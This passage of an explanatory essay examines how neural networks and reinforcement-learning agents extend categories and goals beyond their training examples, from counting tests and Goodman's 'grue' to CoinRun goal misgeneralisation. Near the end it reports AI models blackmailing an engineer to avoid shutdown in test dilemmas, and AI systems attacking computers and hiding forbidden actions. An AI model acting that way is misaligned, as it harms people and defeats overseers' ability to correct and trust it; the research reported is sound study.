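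Newer models still make this mistake, though less often on the tests researchers have given them. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows a familiar thing with the usual number of some part and then with a different number. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

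These questions had four possible answers, but accuracy was nearly as high, at 46.8%, when the models had to supply the number themselves, so guessing alone doesn't explain the improvement over 2.1%. The choice of pictures may still explain part of it, since the newer test changes many different parts. Models were much more likely to miss a removed part than an added one, so a chair with three legs might be harder than one with five. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar drop with other altered images. GPT-5's accuracy was 78.3% on questions about the originals and 46.7% on questions about the altered versions.

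Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the mistake. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have been reacting to the parrot in the picture rather than its name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had been altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average. The main test had reasoning switched off, so it may understate what the newest models can do.

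A model that recognises a chair and then reports that it has four legs is inferring the features from the class, but applying a definition requires the reverse. GPT-5 likewise did better with names than with images in Sattigeri's test of moving parts.

### Old words with new meanings

A definition can also conflict with what a model has learned about a word. Alam (2026) tested this in *Beyond Perception Errors* with finished games such as noughts and crosses. A player with three in a row wins under the usual rule but loses under the reversed one. The boards were the same in both cases, and the question stated which rule applied. Guessing between the two players would give 50% accuracy. Across four games and 14 models, accuracy averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones.

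Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words "KAP" and "POM". Under the reversed rule, for example, the player with fewer pieces was now KAP. Accuracy was 65.4% for the usual rules and 63.1% for the reversed ones, so most of the gap had disappeared. When Alam added that KAP means a favourable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rules fell back to 53.5%. The models had been able to follow the reversed rules, but their existing idea of winning interfered.

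The models did even better with the invented words when they reasoned step by step, reaching about 84% accuracy under the reversed rules and 85% under the usual ones. This suggests that an engineer who wants "chair" to include every stool, or to exclude armchairs, might do better to make up a new name for the class. However, the evidence comes from board games, and a similar gap appeared when Alam described the boards in text. These results show that models can apply a new verbal rule to simple pictures, but not that they could apply one to a room full of furniture.

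### Part names learned from chairs

A description such as "a seat with a knee rest" can introduce a new class only if a network can recognise seats and knee rests in objects other than those it learned the words from. *PartGlot* (Koo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three-dimensional models of chairs. The training data came from a game in which one person described one of three chairs, perhaps as the one with thin legs, so that another person could pick it out.

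The network received the three chairs and the description, and had to choose the right chair. Another program had already divided each chair into about 20 pieces, without naming them. The network weighted each piece based on the description, combined the pieces according to those weights, and used the result to score the chair. It had no labels showing which pieces were legs, but a network is more likely to choose correctly if it gives most of the weight to the legs when the description mentions them.

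After training, Koo and colleagues entered phrases such as "a chair with legs" and looked at which pieces the network gave the most weight. The network had learned to find seats, backs, legs and arms. It was trained only on descriptions and shapes of chairs, but it could also mark out corresponding parts of tables and lamps.

This worked only because of the network's design. When the network received information about the whole shape along with each piece, its weights no longer corresponded to parts, and it could choose the right chair without finding its legs. A network that learns to recognise chairs from complete photographs may have the same problem, since nothing forces it to learn about legs separately. Table legs also look a lot like chair legs, so the result shows only that part names can carry over to similar furniture.

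### How words get their meaning

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more words that the learner didn't understand. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and argued that some words have to get their meaning from contact with the things they refer to. In *Cognition is categorization* (2003), he adds that people learn most of their categories, often through trial and error with correction.

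The main objection to replacing examples with words is that a network may need examples to learn the words. CLIP can use the word "seat" because it trained on pictures with "seat" in their captions, and Lampert's program needed photographs of animals with spots. A verbal definition of a Balans chair may therefore only replace the need for examples of the chair with a need for examples of the words that describe it.

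Harnad replied that someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes from examples can identify a zebra the first time they see one, if they have heard that a zebra is a horse with stripes. A limited number of words learned from examples can therefore describe a huge number of classes. Lampert's 85 attributes, each either present or absent, allow about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, though hardly any of them describe a real animal.

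Menon and Vondrick tested this with the online word game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, both of which became widely known after CLIP was trained. They mixed a few pictures of each with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and had CLIP rank them all. Using GPT-3's descriptions, CLIP put all the Wordle and *Ever Given* pictures in its top ten. Using the names, it found no pictures of Wordle and only one of the ship, which had its name painted on the side.

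The test covered only two distinctive things, and finding a few pictures that fit a description well is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. Even so, the result shows that a description can pick out a class when its name doesn't help. Gideoni and colleagues found that a model couldn't recognise a concept missing from its paired training. A description might succeed there if the model had learned the words for the concept's parts, but this would need its own test.

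Words can replace examples only if someone has found the right features to describe. Harnad discusses people who sort newborn chicks by sex, a skill that takes years of supervised practice. But in 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar told beginners where to look on a chick and which shape to look for. After this short instruction, the beginners sorted photographs about as well as professionals.

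The Balans chair is easy to describe because a few unusual features set it apart. "Chair" is much harder, for the reasons behind step 1, and a network that follows an imperfect description perfectly will repeat the description's mistakes. The words may also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues point out that "mirror" doesn't settle whether to include the frame. They therefore collected answers from three people for each phrase in their main test, and counted SAM 3 as correct if it matched any one of them.

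## Is there a right way to extend a category to cases its examples do not cover?

Suppose a network has learned "chair" from labelled photographs of kitchen chairs and armchairs, and it classifies a beanbag as a cushion. Anyone who calls this a mistake needs a standard other than the examples, since none of them shows a beanbag. Researchers who test networks on overturned chairs avoid this problem, because everyone agrees that a chair on its side is still a chair.

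### Many categories fit the same examples

In 1955 Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show how little a set of examples determines. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for an emerald that miners dig up in 2031.

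Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words one starts from, just as similarity does in Watanabe's argument. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention the date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it. Goodman's explanation was that we trust "green" because people have long used it to make predictions. That describes our habits, but an untrained network has no such history.

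The same thing can happen with furniture, without any dates. If photographers took all the training pictures indoors, the labels fit both "chair" and "chair if indoors, table if outdoors".

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay on how learners narrow down categories, counts the possible categories in a small example. A learner must learn which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, the air warm or cold, the humidity normal or high, and the wind strong or weak. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day. Any set of these could be the category, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible categories.

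Each labelled day rules out half of the remaining categories. Even after 23 labels, two categories remain, and they disagree about the last kind of day. At every stage, exactly half of the remaining categories include any given unlabelled day. A learner that gave them equal weight would therefore never learn anything about an unlabelled day.

The learner does better if it considers only rules that fix some of the four values and leave the rest open, such as "warm and humid". There are 109 of these, counting the rule that accepts no days. Suppose the learner is told that sunny, warm, humid days are good in both strong and weak wind, and that a rainy, cold, humid day with strong wind is bad. Six of the 109 rules fit these three examples. All six require sun, warmth or both, so they all reject the seven other kinds of day that are neither sunny nor warm. Three of the six accept a sunny, warm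 day with normal humidity, and the other three reject it.

The answers about those seven kinds of day come from the restriction as much as from the examples. If the players also enjoy cold, cloudy days without much wind, the learner will be wrong about those days. Machine-learning researchers call such a built-in preference for some rules over others an inductive bias. The essay describes learning as "nearly all inductive bias", because the number of possible categories grows so fast with the number of attributes. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, there are over a trillion kinds of object, and the number of possible categories is two to the power of that number.

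The examples alone don't imply one correct extension, so "correct" could mean the extension the teacher had in mind. The tennis players know which days they like, and the learner can find out by asking them to label another day. Every network has a measure of similarity, which also works as an inductive bias and may not match what the teacher meant.

### Cases that need a decision

Sometimes the teacher has no answer either. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined an animal that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He asked whether we should call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. He thought the existing rules for the word "cat" don't settle this, so people who use the word would have to decide. He called this feature of words open texture. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises the reasoning by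 saying that nobody can foresee every situation in which the question might come up, so no set of rules can cover them all.

In a similar example, Wittgenstein imagined a chair that vanishes when someone walks over to fetch it, reappears a few moments later, solid to the touch, and then vanishes again. He asked whether we have rules for whether such a thing may be called a chair. We don't, and we use the word perfectly well without them.

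Open texture differs from the vagueness in Black's museum, where visitors are unsure about objects already in front of them. The museum could remove that doubt by putting up a sign between two exhibits. Waismann's point also applies to words nobody is currently unsure about. "Gold" has a precise use, but a substance might one day pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a new kind of radiation. Chemists would then have to decide what to call it, whatever boundaries they had previously set for the word.

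*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The gigantic cat could puzzle us because the meaning of "cat" leaves the case open, or because the meaning is clear enough but we don't know some relevant fact, such as whether the animal's parents were cats. In the second case a biologist could discover the answer, so we wouldn't have to decide it.

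When a case does need a decision, some answers can still be better than others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied Waismann's idea to a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its wording may not settle whether it covers roller skates. A judge can ask what the ban is for. Skates are probably fine if the aim is to keep the park quiet, but perhaps not if it is to protect people on foot. Whether a beanbag should count as a chair likewise depends on what the word is being used for, as with the chair that had no seat. Labelled photographs don't record that purpose, so the answer of a network trained on them is at best a guess.

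### Tests that work only in one environment

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes another way an extension can go wrong. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, he contrasts a definition with what he calls a distinction, a test that separates members from non-members in a particular environment. According to an old story, Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes responded by plucking a chicken. Plato then added "with broad flat nails". Armstrong points out that Plato didn't consider whether the chicken might be human. He already knew it wasn't, and he changed his words to fit. "Featherless biped" had been a distinction that worked for the creatures people normally met in Athens.

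"Small and black" is also a distinction for a learner that has met only small black dogs. In that environment, "is it a dog?" and "is it small and black?" always have the same answer, so no test there could show which one the learner has learned to answer. Outside it, a learner that extends the definition, looking for the natural category its examples belong to, will recognise dogs of all sizes and colours, while one that extends the distinction will call black rocks dogs and reject white poodles. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically go wrong out-of-distribution because they have learned a distinction. The networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant fit this description well.

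Armstrong's contrast depends on the word "natural", though. He assumes that the examples have a single natural extension, and concedes that there could be many candidates. Without an independent account of which extensions are natural, "the learner extended the definition" may mean only that the learner reached the extension we wanted. Biology can help with dogs, since a poodle and a black terrier share ancestors and can breed with each other, but there is nothing comparable for chairs.

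Harnad takes a more radical view in an earlier talk, *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* He knew Soviet immigrants in Princeton who picked wild mushrooms, and he was nervous about eating with them. The features they relied on had separated edible mushrooms from the poisonous ones at home, but different poisonous lookalikes might grow in New Jersey. They had learned the category "edible mushroom" against a particular set of alternatives, and Harnad argues that this is true of every category anyone learns from examples. The alternatives are the things the learner has come across and might have confused with members. They can't include everything else in the universe, or the search for distinguishing features might never end.

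Harnad also imagines a machine that has to tell trees from animals in clean, well-placed pictures. It could draw a line across the right part of each picture and count how often the line meets the figure. Two or more crossings would indicate an animal's legs, and one would indicate a tree's trunk. This works until someone shows the machine a tree with a forked trunk or a stork standing on one leg. The machine then has to find new features, and those may fail too when the alternatives change again.

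Armstrong would say that the machine had learned only a distinction, not the definition. Harnad thinks no learner ever gets further than that. Features can work better as the range of alternatives grows, but they remain provisional because nobody can rule out a future case in which they fail. On this view, an engineer should pay as much attention to the things labelled "not a chair" as to the chairs, just as the owner of the small black dogs needed to see a small black rock at least as much as another dog.

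### Extending a category in stages

A learner usually meets unfamiliar cases a few at a time, and Armstrong claims that this can change the category it ends up with. Suppose the learner with the small black dogs first moves to a place that also has wolves and Saint Bernards. It might reasonably decide that wolves are dogs. If it gets used to this category and then moves to a place with every kind of animal, it will probably extend the category to something like "dogs and wolves". Or it might decide that Saint Bernards are too big to be dogs, and end up with a category of small dogs. If it had moved straight to the place with every kind of animal, it would have arrived at the usual category of dogs.

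One reader of the essay found the general claim plausible but the dog example not very convincing, and admitted having no better one. The doubt seems fair, since a person who had called wolves dogs might well change their mind after seeing hundreds of breeds of dog and several packs of wolves. The order of the cases affects the result only if the learner treats its earlier answers as settled.

The order in which a learner meets new cases can affect which ones it accepts. Suppose a learner starts with chairs between 40 and 50 centimetres wide, and accepts anything at most 30 centimetres wider than something it already counts as a chair. It meets an armchair 75 centimetres wide and accepts it. It then accepts a settee 100 centimetres wide, because the settee is 25 centimetres wider than the armchair. If it had met the settee first, it would have compared it with the 50-centimetre chair and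 rejected it. If the learner kept meeting pieces that were each at most 30 centimetres wider than the last, it would eventually accept benches of any width.

Going back to the original examples every time would prevent this drift, but the learner would gain nothing from what it had learned since. Drift is a practical risk when engineers train one network on another network's labels, because the first network's predictions become the second one's examples.

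### Goals taught by example

Engineers also use examples to give AI systems goals. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, when it does well. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The rewarded situations are examples of the goal, and the agent has to generalise from them to new situations.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because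 the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. Further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to move right, rather than to head for the wall beside the coin's usual place.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as "dog" and "small and black" had the same members in Armstrong's first environment. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to settle on whichever goal is easier to learn. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. The later paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

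Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese would be.

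A second maze shows how hard it can be to say which extension is correct. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials counted. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralisation *if* the agent was supposed to collect lines. Nothing in the training favoured shape over colour, so an agent that chose the red line would have had no better reason for its choice, and whether either choice is a mistake depends only on what the designers wanted.

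*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, tried to correct the goal without giving the agent more rewards. An ordinary agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent kept learning on the new levels without any information about rewards there. In one situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck at the end of the level, this agent went back for the coin. An agent can learn from the new levels that the coin and the right-hand end are separate, but not which of the two the designers care about, so the preference for the coin has to come from somewhere else, such as the design of the learning method.

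### Teaching reasons along with examples

Conduct is harder to specify than a coin. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

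The researchers first generated about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, each with a response in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. Its rate of misbehaviour in the test fell only from 22% to 15%. They then replaced the responses with ones in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values. The rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much data.

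But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model seems to have learned something closer to "behave well in this kind of story" than to "behave well". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

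Training worked better on examples in which a user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This data lowered misbehaviour in the test as much as the largest set of test-like dilemmas did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it produced the best overall result in the audits. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how the company wants its models to behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

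They also trained models on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers conclude that examples of good conduct are often not enough by themselves and that explaining the principles behind them helps.

This fits the problem with the tennis days. Ten thousand refusals are compatible with many rules, and an explanation rules out some that the refusals leave open. In an even closer parallel, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*) trained models on documents that discussed how a model should behave, and then on examples of behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values depending on the earlier documents, which gave each model a different inductive bias.

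Explanations don't remove the problem, since a model also has to extend the explanation to new cases. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than the same content presented as conversations, and that their tests cover a limited set of situations. Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He judged that alignment training, meaning training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two assessments are compatible, since the kinds of training that Kutasov and colleagues showed to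 generalise better than others may still not generalise well enough.

### Groupings that most learners might find

Still, nobody expects the next emerald to be blue, and people who have seen a few dogs rarely hesitate to call a poodle a dog. One explanation is that the world contains natural groupings that most capable learners will find.

The essay on tennis days recommends drawing simple boundaries around the places where things cluster. A poodle and a black terrier have the same kind of teeth, bark at strangers and need feeding, so a learner can predict a lot about something from knowing that it is a dog, but hardly anything from knowing only that it is small and black. By this standard "dog" is a better category than "small black thing", even for someone who has never seen a poodle. The essay admits that the advice is a little circular, because a learner already needs some categories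 to notice where things cluster.

Around 2020 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed a similar idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a thing have no effect on anything far away from it. A chair contains a huge number of atoms, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything they need to from its position, shape and weight. Wentworth expects such summaries to be roughly the concepts people use. He also expects a wide range of learners, including AI systems, to arrive at approximately the same ones.

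In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth gave conditions under which this should happen. To illustrate them, suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one learner sees the first 500 tosses while another sees the next 500. Each will probably estimate the chance of heads to within about four percentage points. Once someone knows the exact chance, seeing the first 500 tosses doesn't help them predict the rest. The chance of heads is therefore a summary that learners can find from different evidence, and it contains all the information the two halves share. If "dog" is a summary of this kind, two children who have met different dogs should end up with much the same concept.

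Some evidence supports the hypothesis. In 1928 the biologist Ernst Mayr found that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 species of bird that he distinguished. Neural networks trained on different data also tend to agree about broad categories, though most of these networks learned from pictures that people chose and text that people wrote. The people of the Arfak Mountains had the same kind of eyes and brain as Mayr, so their agreement with him doesn't show what categories a very different learner would find.

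The evidence is weaker for things that people make. In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers and judge how similar they were. The three groups agreed much more about similarity than about which containers should share a name. The line between "bottle" and "jar" seems to be partly conventional, and the line between "chair" and "stool" may be too. A learner could group all furniture by similarity and still need to be told where English speakers separate chairs from stools.

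Learners might also converge on groupings that people don't use. Separately trained networks often share the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which may be natural for a network but useless to people.

Natural groupings can also compete with one another. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect no agent to learn a goal like "collect grue things". It helps less in CoinRun, where the coin and the right-hand end of the level are both simple, natural goals, or in the maze, where the agent had to choose between a colour and a shape. The designers of CoinRun would still have to move the coin in a few training levels to show the agent that the coin was the goal.
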